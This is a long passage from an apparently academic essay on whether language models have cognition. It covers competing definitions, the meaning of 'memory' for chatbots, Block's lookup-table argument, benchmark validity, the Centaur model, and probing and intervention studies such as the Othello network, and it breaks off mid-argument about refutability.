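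Buckner's theory also helps assess the claim that language models only learn statistical associations. Psychologists used to treat "associative" and "cognitive" as rival explanations, until associative models began to pass tests of cognition. One such model, based on the rat hippocampus, can choose B over D because it stores combinations of items, so some of one item's value passes to others that have appeared with it. Buckner argues that this may describe how a rat's cognition works rather than show that the rat lacks it, since the same mechanism would probably support other properties in the cluster. If he is right, calling a language model associative does not settle whether it has cognition.

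A current chatbot would do well on several of the eight properties, including context-sensitivity and abstract learning. Models gave the familiar answer to the surgeon riddle even after someone had changed the story, which looks like a failure of inhibition. But even if a chatbot did well on all eight, researchers would have to look inside the network to find out whether one mechanism was responsible.

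### Cells, brains and chatbots on one map

In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) define cognition as a graded capacity to sense, process and act on information. They focus more on how systems differ than on which ones have cognition, so they place them on three maps, each with three axes. The first map covers systems without a nervous system, such as bacteria and slime moulds. The second covers animals with brains, along with robots and other artificial agents. The third covers people paired with AI systems, including both a man with a robot vacuum cleaner and a lonely person dependent on a chatbot.

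The second map best shows how one definition can include humans and machines and still keep them apart. Its axes are computational complexity, interaction between agents, and agency. Animals spread out along the agency axis, while artificial systems bunch together at high computational complexity and low agency. Agency here means roughly how much a system's own choices matter for its continued existence, and Solé and colleagues suggest a formula for it:

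*J*(π) = expected value of ∫₀ᵀ *V*(*x*, *E*) d*t*

agency = |∂*J*/∂π|

*V* is the system's distance from breaking down, given its own state *x* and the state of its environment *E*. The policy π is the rule the system uses to choose actions, and *J* adds up *V* over a period *T*. Agency is high if a small change in the policy makes a large difference to *J*. A gazelle that chooses badly near a lion may die within a minute, whereas a chatbot goes on existing after a bad answer, and people can pause, copy or restart it.

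The maps are less precise than the formula. They have no units and show systems' positions only relative to one another, so they can't be used to measure how far a chatbot is from a gazelle. But the formula seems to give the wrong result in some cases. If a company deleted every coding agent that failed its tests, the agents' choices would matter a great deal for their survival, and the formula would assign them more agency although nothing inside them had changed. Solé and colleagues could reply that real agency requires a system to maintain itself, as they say elsewhere, but the formula does not include that condition.

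### A shared criterion based on process

Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, use "intelligence" and "cognition" interchangeably for the activity of trying something, failing and revising it. On this view a painter's discarded studies are part of her cognition, and the finished painting is only a trace of it. The same cycle occurs in a swarm of bees choosing a nest site and, in part, in machine learning. The paper describes seven features of the process, with a sign of each that an observer can look for in a person or a machine, and judges which of them different AI systems carry out:

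| Feature | Sign to look for | Verdict on coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Trial and revision | Failed attempts shape the final result | Carried out |
| Extension over time | Earlier work changes later work, even without stored records | Only displayed |
| Engagement with uncertainty | The solver notices that a problem is badly posed and holds off answering | Only displayed |
| Feedback from the material | The solver changes course when something does not work | Carried out |
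| Framing | The solver forms its own view of which problem matters | Absent |
| Accountability to others | A challenge changes how the solver sees the problem | Absent |
| Formation | Past work changes how the solver approaches the next problem | Only displayed |

A feature is "only displayed" when the output makes it seem present but it is not. Richardson and colleagues propose tests to distinguish displayed features from real ones. One test gives people and machines a problem that lacks the information needed to solve it but is worded as if it had a single answer. The tester records whether they notice the missing information, consider other interpretations of the problem, and refrain from a confident answer.

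The paper also grades how closely two systems match. They are weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs, strongly equivalent if they share the seven features, and "hard" equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and basic operations. A brain and a language model need not be hard equivalent, just as a person and a swarm of bees need not be. Weak equivalence is too easy to achieve. Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments, predicts human choices better than models designed for specific tasks. But it often keeps matching people's choices even when researchers remove the instructions or make them misleading, so it probably does not reach those choices as people do.

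This is a useful standard for research, art and other work that takes many attempts, but it is harder to accept as a definition of all cognition. Someone who recognises her brother across a street makes no drafts and is accountable to nobody, but psychologists would call this recognition cognitive.

### One general term, many kinds

A definition of cognition can cover both humans and machines without implying that they are alike in every way. Gold and iron are both metals, but only iron rusts. Someone who learns only that a ring is metal can expect it to conduct electricity but cannot conclude that it will rust. Buckner likewise treats cognition as a general kind with more specific kinds under it. If a person and a language model both have cognition, we can expect them to share the properties in the definition, but we cannot infer that the model gets bored just because people do.

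Naming the particular process is safer still. Shevlin and Halina (2019), in *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, think researchers can describe machines with broad words such as "learning" and "memory" without much trouble. They recommend more caution with rich psychological terms, such as "awareness", "agency" and "theory of mind", because scientists still argue about when these apply even to animals.

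Shevlin and Halina discuss ToMnet, a "Theory of Mind neural network" that learned to predict how simple agents would move around a grid and passed a test of false belief. Psychologists would say that it predicted behaviour without attributing beliefs to anyone. Shevlin and Halina consider this the more interesting result because it shows that a system can pass the traditional test that way. A report that said only that ToMnet had a theory of mind would have left this finding out.

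### What a system does and how it does it

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, imagine a model that has learned a general method for addition, different from the one people use. They think the model is competent at addition because its method, unlike a table of memorised sums, works for numbers it has never seen. We can therefore say that the model adds without implying that it adds the way people do.

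Millière and Rathkopf use the term mechanistic chauvinism for denying this competence merely because the method is not human. They describe a second form of anthropocentric bias, auxiliary oversight, which is the assumption that a model's failure always shows that it lacks the ability being tested, even though something else may have caused the failure.

In one study, people did better than language models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. In another case, a model had to fill in the blank in a passage about someone who was making lamps from glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the ____ were too big. The model preferred "jars" when researchers allowed it only a few steps of internal computation,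 and "glow sticks" when they allowed it more.

Buckner calls a related mistake "anthropofabulation", or judging other species or machines against an exaggerated idea of human ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of someone who expects near-perfect grammar from a neural network but overlooks people's own grammatical mistakes.

Researchers still have to start from human cognition, the one undisputed case. Millière and Rathkopf accept this, but want human abilities to guide the search rather than serve as a list of requirements.

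They also say that a definition should leave out what a system is physically made of, because otherwise silicon machines would fail by definition and no experiment could change that. This seems right for addition, which nobody thinks requires a metabolism, but it is premature as a rule for all of cognition. Keijzer and others connect cognition with metabolism because they think the connection explains something about organisms, and anyone who excludes the body from the start is assuming they are wrong.

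### Profiles, new words and qualified words

A profile of strengths and weaknesses also makes it harder to mistake a machine for a person. Both the tests that DeepMind proposes and the seven features of process would produce one. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026), written by two people who work at an AI company, argues for profiles over rankings because one model may be more accurate than another but worse at judging how likely it is to be right, or more fluent but easier to talk into a mistake. Fluency and competence often go together in people, so we tend to assume that a fluent speaker is competent. A profile lists the two separately. It can still mislead if it is drawn entirely from a list of human abilities, because it will leave out anything that only machines do.

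Machine abilities may need their own terms. Shevlin and Halina note that image-recognition systems outperform people on many medical scans but can make absurd mistakes when someone alters a picture in just the right way. They might mistake a toaster for an emu, which a person is unlikely to do. The word "perception" suggests the human pattern of strengths and errors, so a new term might describe these systems better. Psychologists have already introduced terms, such as "implicit bias" and "motivated reasoning", that are now part of everyday speech.

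Millière and Rathkopf expect that research on language models could eventually produce new categories. They describe small networks that learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2. Partway through training, such a network already contained a general method for the sums, but memorised answers still interfered, and it did badly on new sums until further training removed them. Neither "it knows how to add" nor "it has only memorised the answers" describes a network in that state well.

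A less drastic option is to qualify a familiar word. Chalmers says that a system has a "quasi-belief" if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. A chatbot that consistently gives travel advice suited to Madrid being in Spain has the quasi-belief that Madrid is in Spain. The prefix leaves open whether it also has the belief. Ascribing a quasi-belief is an even weaker claim than the modest ascription of belief that Grzankowski and colleagues defend, because it requires nothing in particular inside the system. The term lets people who disagree about machine minds describe the same behaviour in the same words, but it applies so easily that we could probably interpret a thermostat as quasi-believing that the room is cold. Readers may also hear "quasi" as "fake" and take the term to imply that the system has no real belief.

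### Memory in a friend and in a chatbot

Suppose Priya tells a friend and a chatbot on Monday that she is allergic to peanuts. On Friday she asks both what to have for dinner, and neither suggests satay.

The friend remembered because something in his brain had changed, whereas the chatbot's model had the same weights on Monday and Friday. On Monday, Priya's message was in the model's context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. Hayles describes this window as the model's working memory. When the conversation ended, the software around the model saved a note, "User is allergic to peanuts". On Friday, the software put this note into a new context window, ahead of Priya's question.

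We could define memory as storing information from an earlier event and using it to guide later behaviour. By this definition, both the friend and the chatbot (the model together with its software) have memory. We can therefore predict that if Priya had said "pistachios" by mistake on Monday, both would probably have avoided the wrong food on Friday.

Much else that is true of the friend can't be inferred about the chatbot. The friend may remember the conversation itself, such as where he was sitting and how worried Priya looked. The chatbot has only a sentence in a file, and it would have made the same suggestion on Friday if a stranger had typed that sentence. So "it remembers my allergy" may be true even if "it remembers talking to me" is false. If the friend forgot, Priya might wonder whether he cared about her, but a missing note may only mean that the software failed to save it. A friend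 who has seen someone have an allergic reaction may also start asking other guests about allergies, but Priya's note gives us no reason to expect the chatbot to ask its other users.

The reverse inference also fails. A programmer can open the chatbot's file and read the note, but that gives a neuroscientist no reason to expect a sentence about peanuts in the friend's brain.

Even a simple comparison of how quickly people and models forget depends on which kind of storage we mean. In a model of how ideas spread, Solé and colleagues describe an agent's retained exposure to an idea, *R*, with an equation of this form:

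d*R*/d*t* = α(*C* − *R*)

*C* is how much of the idea is currently in circulation, and α is how quickly *R* follows it. They assume that α is larger for people, so people forget sooner when an idea goes out of fashion. The assumption is reasonable for a language model's weights, which can preserve the influence of old texts for as long as people use the model, but wrong for a context window, which loses everything when the conversation ends unless the software saves it. A note doesn't fade, but it disappears if someone deletes it.

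Richardson and colleagues would say that the chatbot only displays extension over time. They require the solver itself to carry earlier work forward, and they would test this by removing its stored notes. Yet their examples of extension over time in nature include the trails that animals leave behind. They also describe a slime mould that avoids places it has already explored by sensing its own slime, and they call this a memory stored in the environment. Wiping the slime away would erase that memory. If the slime is part of how the mould remembers, they need to explain why the notes are not part of how the chatbot remembers. They might answer that they are judging the model without its software, but then they should also judge the mould without its slime.

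Failing their test would not show that the chatbot lacks cognition. A surgeon removed much of the medial temporal lobes of a patient known as H.M., who afterwards had great difficulty forming new memories. Buckner mentions that H.M. still enjoyed crosswords and conversation. Without notes, H.M. would probably have done badly on many tests of whether earlier work carried over, but nobody thinks he had no cognition. The test would measure a particular kind of memory, and researchers should report the result that way.

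### Words bring their associations with them

A user who sees the word "memory" on a screen may never read the researchers' definition, and probably thinks of human memory. Many critics think this happens whatever researchers write in their papers, so careful definitions do little to prevent the confusion.

Shevlin and Halina share part of this worry. They think some psychological terms are "thick concepts", which carry a value judgment along with a description. A paper about "intrinsically motivated agents" may lead readers to think the machines have desires or even moral responsibility. They exempt "memory" and "learning" because they thought people were unlikely to confuse the technical senses of these words with the psychological ones. This was reasonable in 2019, when few people had long conversations with a computer. Today a chatbot can write "I remember how hard that week was for you",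 which makes the two senses much easier to confuse.

The confusion can also affect how people think about humans. Bender (2024) discusses Baria and Cross's argument that comparing brains and computers credits the computer with "more wisdom than is due" and the human mind with too little complexity. Someone used to calling a saved note a memory may come to imagine a friend's memory as a saved note. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* criticizes AI researchers for a history of mistaking their artefacts for theories of cognition, or even for minds.

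Deroy (2023), in *The Ethics of Terminology*, examines why institutions keep using the phrase "trustworthy AI" despite heavy criticism. She disputes their justifications, which appeal to supposedly existing facts, such as what AI is, how people think of it or how the law classifies it. If she is right, people who write official documents are responsible for what a word leads others to believe, even when they can show that a machine meets the word's definition.

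Avoiding the word can also mislead people. If a company said its chatbot had no memory because only people really remember, Priya might tell it things she would never want stored.

Associations can also fade with use. People have talked about computer memory for decades without expecting computers to recall experiences as humans do. But chatbots, unlike laptops, can converse about people's personal lives, so the word may not lose its associations as easily when applied to them.

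A better reply is to choose words for the audience. A research paper can say "memory" and define it, while the chatbot's settings can say "saved notes", which is just as accurate and suggests less. Researchers could also test how much the wording matters by telling one group of users that a chatbot "remembers" them, a second that it "keeps notes" about them, and a third that it "remembers" them, with a one-sentence definition of the word. They could then ask everyone whether the chatbot would miss them if they stopped writing. If the third group answered like the second, a definition would be enough to remove the unwanted associations. If it answered like the first, the critics would be right that defining the word does not help.

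## Whether passing a test shows the capacity

Priya's friend and her chatbot both kept peanuts out of her dinner, the friend because he remembered her allergy and the chatbot because its software read a saved note. Someone who defines memory as passing a test will say that both have memory, because both passed. A critic will answer that different processes can produce the same performance, and that some of them may not count as memory. Language models now pass so many tests that much of the argument about whether they think depends on who is right.

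### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that performance cannot be enough to show that a system has a capacity. The opposite view is appealing because it would look like prejudice to deny understanding to something that behaves as a speaker does. Michael Dummett, for example, had written that if a Martian learned a human language, or a robot behaved in every way essential to a speaker, we would have as much right to say it knew what the language means as we have with a person, however different its internal mechanisms were.

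Before arguing against the view that intelligence is passing a conversation test, Block strengthened it. As first stated, the view implies that the test can never be wrong, even when a gullible judge takes a crude program for a person. He therefore considered a more careful definition, on which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. "Intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. This definition doesn't depend on a judge, and a paralysed person who could otherwise reply sensibly still meets it. It also seems to survive the usual objection to behavioural definitions, that an actor can fake the behaviour. An actor can groan without being in pain, but it is hard to see how anyone could fake intelligence perfectly without having it.

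Block then described a machine that does so:

1. Programmers consider every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words, so the number of strings is enormous but finite.
2. They keep the strings that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. To make the replies consistent, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
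3. When someone types a sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
4. When the person answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues in this way until the hour is up.

The machine can reply sensibly to anything, so it is intelligent by the definition. But Block thinks it plainly has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. The definition is therefore false, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

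A defender of the definition could accuse Block of giving "intelligent" a new meaning. Block answers with the story of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius until people learn that he is copying each grandmaster's moves against the other. The comparison isn't exact, since Jones would be helpless without the grandmasters, whereas the machine needs no one's help once it has been programmed. But the story does show that concern with process is part of the ordinary concept of intelligence, because we already let facts about the method overturn a judgment based on performance.

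Nobody could build Block's machine. He supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred of them. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that he is refuting a claim about what intelligence is, and a counterexample to such a claim only has to be possible. This is a good answer, but it means that the argument defeats a definition of intelligence as performance without showing that tests are useless. If no real system could hold a long conversation by looking up complete replies, then a long and sensible conversation may still be excellent evidence that a system is doing something better than that.

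The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested amending the definition so that a system must reply sensibly without its search becoming unmanageably large. Block pointed out that this gives up the original position, because it adds a condition on what happens inside the system.

Block agreed with Dummett about the Martians. He ruled out one kind of process but did not require a human one. He admitted, though, that he could not say exactly what his machine lacks beyond a certain "richness" of processing, and many kinds of processing fall between a list of stored conversations and a human mind.

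### How far a language model resembles it

Millière and Buckner explain that language models are not literally machines of this kind. They memorise some passages word for word, but they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, and the amount they can memorise is limited. Even a trillion weights (10¹²) is far smaller than 10¹⁵⁰⁰. Nobody wrote the models' replies in advance, either. Block expected that if engineers ever built an intelligent machine, they would do it by giving it general ways of learning and solving problems. He thought its intelligence would then be its own, just as a child's is, however hard the parents worked to produce it.

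Block considers his machine unintelligent because its processing is extremely simple. He says it would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, with no programmers to borrow from. Sceptics liken language models to the machine because the models also get their material from people, but this isn't enough to show that the models lack intelligence, since students also learn from what other people wrote.

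A better comparison is with a hybrid that Block mentions, which combines a smaller stock of stored conversations with a bag of tricks. Modern sceptics describe something similar when they say that models do well on problems close to their training examples and badly on those further away. Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval" is a version of this view, and *Representation in large language models* illustrates how it could work with a toy translator that sorts words by their pairs of neighbouring letters. The translator has stored "kitten" with the French *chaton*, so it also gives *chaton*, correctly, for "kitty", a new word that shares several of those pairs.

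The paper argues that this is no alternative to explaining a model by its internal representations, because the translator compares new words with stored representations of letter pairs. That seems right, but what a system represents matters a great deal. If the translator had never seen "mitten", it would translate that as *chaton* too, since the word shares four of its five letter pairs with "kitten". The translator represents spelling and nothing about cats. We could learn this from its mistake with "mitten" but not from its success with "kitty".

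### Performance and competence

The same paper illustrates the gap between performance and underlying competence with the example of Maha, who is driving home from work by a familiar route when her partner asks her to collect the children from school. She has never driven to the school from there, but she arrives home with the children. She may have used a map, tried every street until she found the school, or followed a rule such as "take every right turn" that happens to work in her neighbourhood. If she had come home without the children, she might still have had an excellent map but met a closed road.

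Researchers who study animals have both credited them with capacities they lack and missed capacities they have, and *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* recommends that AI researchers learn from these mistakes. Dogs, for example, once seemed to lack object permanence, the ability to keep track of things that are out of sight. In the test, an experimenter hid a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward. Later researchers discovered that the container distracted the dogs, which followed it instead of the reward. Several other measures now suggest that dogs have object permanence.

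Arithmetic with large numbers may have misled people about language models in the same way. A common number such as 100 or 99 may reach the model as a single token. In a sum like 100100100 + 999999, the chunks the model receives may not line up the way digits do on paper. Models did much better when researchers reduced this problem, so the original failures had more to do with how the numbers reached the model than with whether it could add.

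Clever Hans, a horse that became famous in the 1900s for solving arithmetic problems, is the standard warning against the opposite mistake, inferring a capacity from a passed test. His owner was unknowingly giving him subtle cues to the right answers. A badly made test can also give a language model cues. BERT, an early language model, did well on tests that asked whether one sentence follows from another, but it relied partly on whether the first sentence contained all the words of the second. This works for "The judge thanked the lawyer on Monday" and "The judge thanked the lawyer". It fails if the second sentence is "The lawyer thanked the judge", and BERT did badly on a test that researchers built from cases like this.

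A researcher could misuse these lessons by blaming the tokens whenever a favourite model fails and suspecting a Clever Hans effect whenever a rival's model succeeds. But both explanations can be tested. If the tokens caused the failure, changing how the numbers reach the model should improve its answers, and if a cue caused the success, removing it should make the answers worse. The dog researchers found the distraction, rather than just excusing their dogs, and tested the ability in other ways.

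### What benchmarks measure

Most evidence about the abilities of language models comes from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews the construct validity of benchmarks, or how well they measure what their makers say they measure. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model screened out most of those, and 29 expert reviewers chose the final 445 and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

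Most of the benchmarks (78.2%) defined what they measured, but the reviewers judged that 47.8% of those definitions concerned something with many definitions or no clear one. So only about two in five benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Just over half of all the benchmarks (53.4%) offered any evidence of validity, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. These percentages are approximate, because agreement on 46 papers that two people reviewed averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

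Even a sensible-looking test can measure less than its name suggests. Bean and colleagues mention benchmarks that reuse questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score is weak evidence of how a model would handle awkward ones. Bean and colleagues recommend that every benchmark begin with a precise operational definition. They can't mean this in Bridgman's strict sense, because the test would then define the capacity, and they could not have reviewed whether benchmarks measure what they claim to.

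Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for the problem in the scores. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and set aside eight benchmarks that gave unreliable or uninformative rankings. They then applied Campbell and Fiske's old advice, which implies that reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more like one another than like benchmarks of something else.

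Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with one another. The researchers also checked whether a single ability score for each model could predict its answers on two benchmarks as well as two separate scores could. On an accuracy scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, using separate scores improved the predictions by only 0.011 on average for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. On this evidence, reasoning tests differ from knowledge tests no more than they differ from one another.

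In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept. Benchmarks that used a language model to grade answers tended to agree with one another, whatever they were supposed to measure.

In BBQ, a popular test of social bias, a model might read that Maria and John often go to the gym together and then have to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. This is worrying because companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias.

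Reasoning and knowledge scores may have risen together in the study because the open models varied so much in size, from half a billion weights to 685 billion. If a school gave geography and algebra tests to pupils aged five to eighteen, the scores would also rise together, because older pupils do better at both, but this would not show that the two tests measure the same ability. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability, so their study leaves open whether models have a separate capacity to reason. It does show that a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is poor evidence that a model reasons well as opposed to knowing a lot, which is what Bubeck and Kambhampati disagree about.

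### Predicting people without working like them

Centaur is a language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. Its makers presented it as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition, and reported that training it on human choices had brought its internal states closer to human brain activity. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue that such results do not show that Centaur works like a person. They use the term "ascription fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that, when a machine matches human behaviour, the theory that explains the humans also explains the machine.

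They concentrated on a game called the two-step task. A player chooses one of two rockets, each of which flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. The player then chooses one of two aliens on that planet, who gives the player either treasure or junk. Each alien's chance of giving treasure changes slowly over the game. Suppose a rocket goes to its less usual planet and the player finds treasure there. A player who repeats whatever led to treasure will choose the same rocket again, while a player with a model of the game will switch, because the other rocket usually goes to that planet. People use a mixture of the two strategies, and Centaur reproduced their mixture.

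Da Pelo and colleagues gave five general-purpose language models a file about the game's rewards, with no training on human choices. They then measured how well each system predicted what people had done:

error = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(choice)

Here *p* is the probability the system gave to the choice a person made, and *N* is the number of choices. A system that always gave the person's choice a probability of 60% would have an error of 0.51.

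| System | Average error | Equivalent probability for the person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick with the file | 0.54 | 58% |
| GPT-5.1 or GPT-4o with the file | 0.55 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the file | 0.56 | 57% |
| DeepSeek R1 with the file | 0.58 | 56% |
| Psychologists' model of the task | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1, from which Centaur was made | 0.63 | 53% |
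| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |

Four of the five rivals did significantly worse than Centaur. The fifth did not, but there may have been too little data to detect a difference. The figures are also not strictly comparable, because the researchers estimated the rivals' probabilities by asking them for each choice 150 times.

The file matters more than either of these problems because it showed the models which choices would pay off in the current round. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed this information for two of the models, those models' errors rose to 0.67 and 0.69, hardly better than guessing. Centaur had only the history of the game, so the comparison was unfair to it. But the unfairness also supports the argument, because no human player can see the rewards in advance. The rival models therefore cannot have been choosing as people do, yet they predicted people's choices better than Centaur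 did.

Even so, these systems are weaker counterexamples than Block's machine. Almost everyone agrees that a list of stored conversations does not think, but these systems are language models, and whether language models think is the question in dispute. Someone who believes that GPT-5.1 has cognition can accept all of the experiment's results. The results support the narrower conclusion that a system can predict human choices well without making choices the way humans do.

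The brain data have a similar weakness. Da Pelo and colleagues showed language models an example of activity levels in 14 brain regions and had them produce such levels for each choice. The best model's patterns correlated at 0.93 with those from human brain scans. It may have done this mostly by imitating the example, since the pattern across regions stays fairly stable during the game. Centaur's developers instead decoded brain activity from the model's internal states, so its lower correlation of about 0.37 is not a worse result. The experiment shows that a high correlation can be easy to achieve, but it doesn't show that Centaur's correlation was.

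Da Pelo and colleagues also scored Centaur on a "Minimal Cognitive Grid", in which half the score depends on whether a system uses the mechanisms that theories of human cognition describe. Centaur got 0.42 out of 1. It lost marks because it does not learn from each reward by adjusting its weights, does not explicitly calculate where each rocket is likely to lead, and lacks the human limit of three or four items in working memory. This is a fair standard for a theory of human cognition, which is what Centaur's makers hoped for, but it would be a strange one for cognition in general, because a machine would lose marks for having a larger working memory than people have.

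### Reading a network and changing it

Maha's success does not show whether she used a map, but someone could look in her car. A map there would show that she had the information. To find out whether she used it, they could secretly redraw a street on the map and see whether she took a wrong turn.

Researchers can study a neural network by decoding its internal activity or by intervening on it. Decoding usually relies on a probe, a simple classifier like those Silva and colleagues trained on coding agents. If a probe can tell from a translation model's internal activity whether the input was English or French, the activity carries that information. But the network may not use it, just as drivers don't use the information a printed map carries about the factory's ink. To intervene, researchers change the internal activity and see whether the output changes as they would expect if the network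 relied on that information.

*Representation in large language models* explains why both matter. Its definition of representation is stricter than the one common in machine learning, where almost anything between input and output counts. An internal state *R* represents a feature *z* if it meets four conditions:

- *R* carries information about *z*, so that *I*(*R*, *z*) = *H*(*R*) − *H*(*R*|*z*) is greater than zero. *H* measures uncertainty, so this means that knowing *z* makes *R* less uncertain.
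- The system is able to use this information.
- Using it enables behaviour related to *z* that holds up when circumstances change a little.
- *R* helps to cause that behaviour.

Decoding addresses the first condition and, if the probe is simple enough, the second. The other two require intervention.

The clearest experiment used a small network that plays Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. Li and colleagues trained it on the move lists of millions of games, without giving it the rules or a board. At its best, 99.99% of the moves it suggested were legal. To check whether it had memorised the games, they trained it again on data that left out a quarter of the possible games, then tested it on the full range. Its moves were still legal 99.98% of the time, although it could not have memorised positions that were missing from its training data.

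Nanda and colleagues then trained a simple probe to read the state of every square from the network's internal activity. The probe worked when they labelled each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. Li's group had labelled the discs "black" or "white" and had succeeded only with more complicated probes. So a simple probe may fail simply because researchers are looking for the information in the wrong form.

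Nanda's group then chose a square and added a particular set of numbers to the activity at each layer, which changed the network's internal record of the disc there from "yours" to "mine" or the reverse. The list of moves stayed the same, but the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. If the network had stored the board without using it, its predictions should not have changed.

The researchers also found that late in a game the network often computes its move before it computes the state of the board. By then almost every empty square is a legal move, so the network can select a move without first computing the board. Its performance looks equally good early and late in the game, even though the process behind it differs.

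This is strong evidence that one small network uses an internal map of a game, and it rules out a simple table of stored games. Researchers have also intervened on models of ordinary language. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should continue with "are", not "is". Millière and Buckner report that when researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's activity, the model became worse at this kind of agreement. In a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found a pattern of activity that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they raised this pattern to ten times its normal strength, Claude began to say that it was the bridge.

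An intervention that leaves the answer unchanged is harder to interpret. If lightning and a kitchen fire would each burn down a house, preventing only one of them will not save it. Neural networks often have several parts that can do the same job, so a state may contribute to an answer even if removing it does not change the answer.

### Which definitions this evidence can reach

Many cognitive scientists think that human and animal cognition works by processing representations, so finding representations in language models makes the models better candidates for cognition. The Othello network has such representations, which Block's machine lacks. But *Representation in large language models* deliberately leaves open whether they amount to thoughts, beliefs or understanding. How much they matter depends on the definition of cognition.

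| What the definition requires | What evidence from inside could add |
|---|---|
| Information processing (Byrne) | Nothing, since language models already meet it |
| An internal structure that mirrors the thing understood (model-based accounts of understanding) | It could show that the structure exists and that the model uses it |
| Using a model to look ahead (Webb) | It could show that a changed prediction leads to a changed choice |
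| Several kinds of flexibility with one shared mechanism (Buckner) | It could show whether one mechanism is responsible |
| A state that works like a belief (Fodor) | It could show that altering the state changes both what the model says and what it does |
| A high enough score | Nothing, since the score settles the matter |
| Consciousness (Searle) | Nothing without an accepted theory of consciousness |
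| A living body that keeps itself going | Nothing, whatever the network represents |

The table puts people who care only about scores beside people who require a living body, because neither group needs a probe. But someone who starts with scores may still need one. For example, anyone who accepts Google DeepMind's definition of reasoning needs a probe, because that definition typically excludes automatic pattern matching.

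Experiments can only partly establish that a model has cognition in Heyes's conservative sense. An intervention could show that a model reaches an answer through stable intermediate conclusions, as researchers found when Claude identified Texas as a step toward answering "Austin". That would satisfy someone who thinks reasoning consists of such steps. Boghossian would also require that the model take its premises to justify its conclusion, and nobody has said what pattern of activity would count as doing that.

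Researchers who deny that cognition involves representations may be the hardest to persuade. An ecological psychologist can accept every result about the Othello network and still say that how the network plays has little to do with how a living animal finds its way around.

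## Whether the claims can be refuted

An ecological psychologist who is unmoved by every result about the Othello network is being consistent, but it is fair to ask what result could have changed their mind. It is just as fair to ask this of someone who is sure that Claude thinks.

A claim is refutable if some possible observation would count against it. "This kettle boils a litre of water in three minutes" is refutable because anyone with a watch can check it. "This is a good kettle" can't be refuted until the speaker says what makes a kettle good.

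No experiment can refute a stipulated definition, such as a biologist's decision to use "cognition" only for what living things do. The claim that language models have cognition is too loose to test until someone defines the word. Under Webb's definition, the claim requires roughly that the models look ahead with an internal model before they act, and an experiment could show that they don't.

Some definitions of cognition nearly settle whether language models have it. If cognition is information processing, they do, and if it requires a living body, they don't. Both verdicts can still be refuted. The first, for example, would be false if people were secretly typing ChatGPT's answers. But neither verdict would change if a model proved a new theorem or made a new blunder.

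### How each side avoids losing

A sceptic can deny that a machine could have the capacity at all. Hussain and colleagues cite a warning by Sean Trott and colleagues (2023) that rejecting LLM cognition axiomatically can lead to positions with no testable implications. Suppose a model is tested on whether it can track people's false beliefs. Someone who holds that language models cannot understand beliefs, whatever they do, has no reason to expect a pass or a fail, and the result will not change their view.

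Another way to avoid refutation is to name a test and replace it once a machine has passed. Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024), in *Do Zombies Understand?*, describe a 70-year trend of this kind. Researchers used chess as a stand-in for understanding for nearly 50 years, then turned to Go once programs could beat every human player. The same happened with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The makers of one popular dataset had called the task fundamental to understanding language, but researchers tested fewer models on it once scores levelled off.

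Enthusiasts, too, can make their claims hard to refute. They can define cognition so broadly that everything qualifies, or blame every failure on the prompt, tokenization or a lapse of attention. They can also say that cognition comes in degrees and that the model has some. This may well be true, but unless they say how much, almost any failure is compatible with it.

Probability theory shows what these moves have in common:

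odds that it thinks, after a result = odds before × *P*(result | it thinks) / *P*(result | it does not think)

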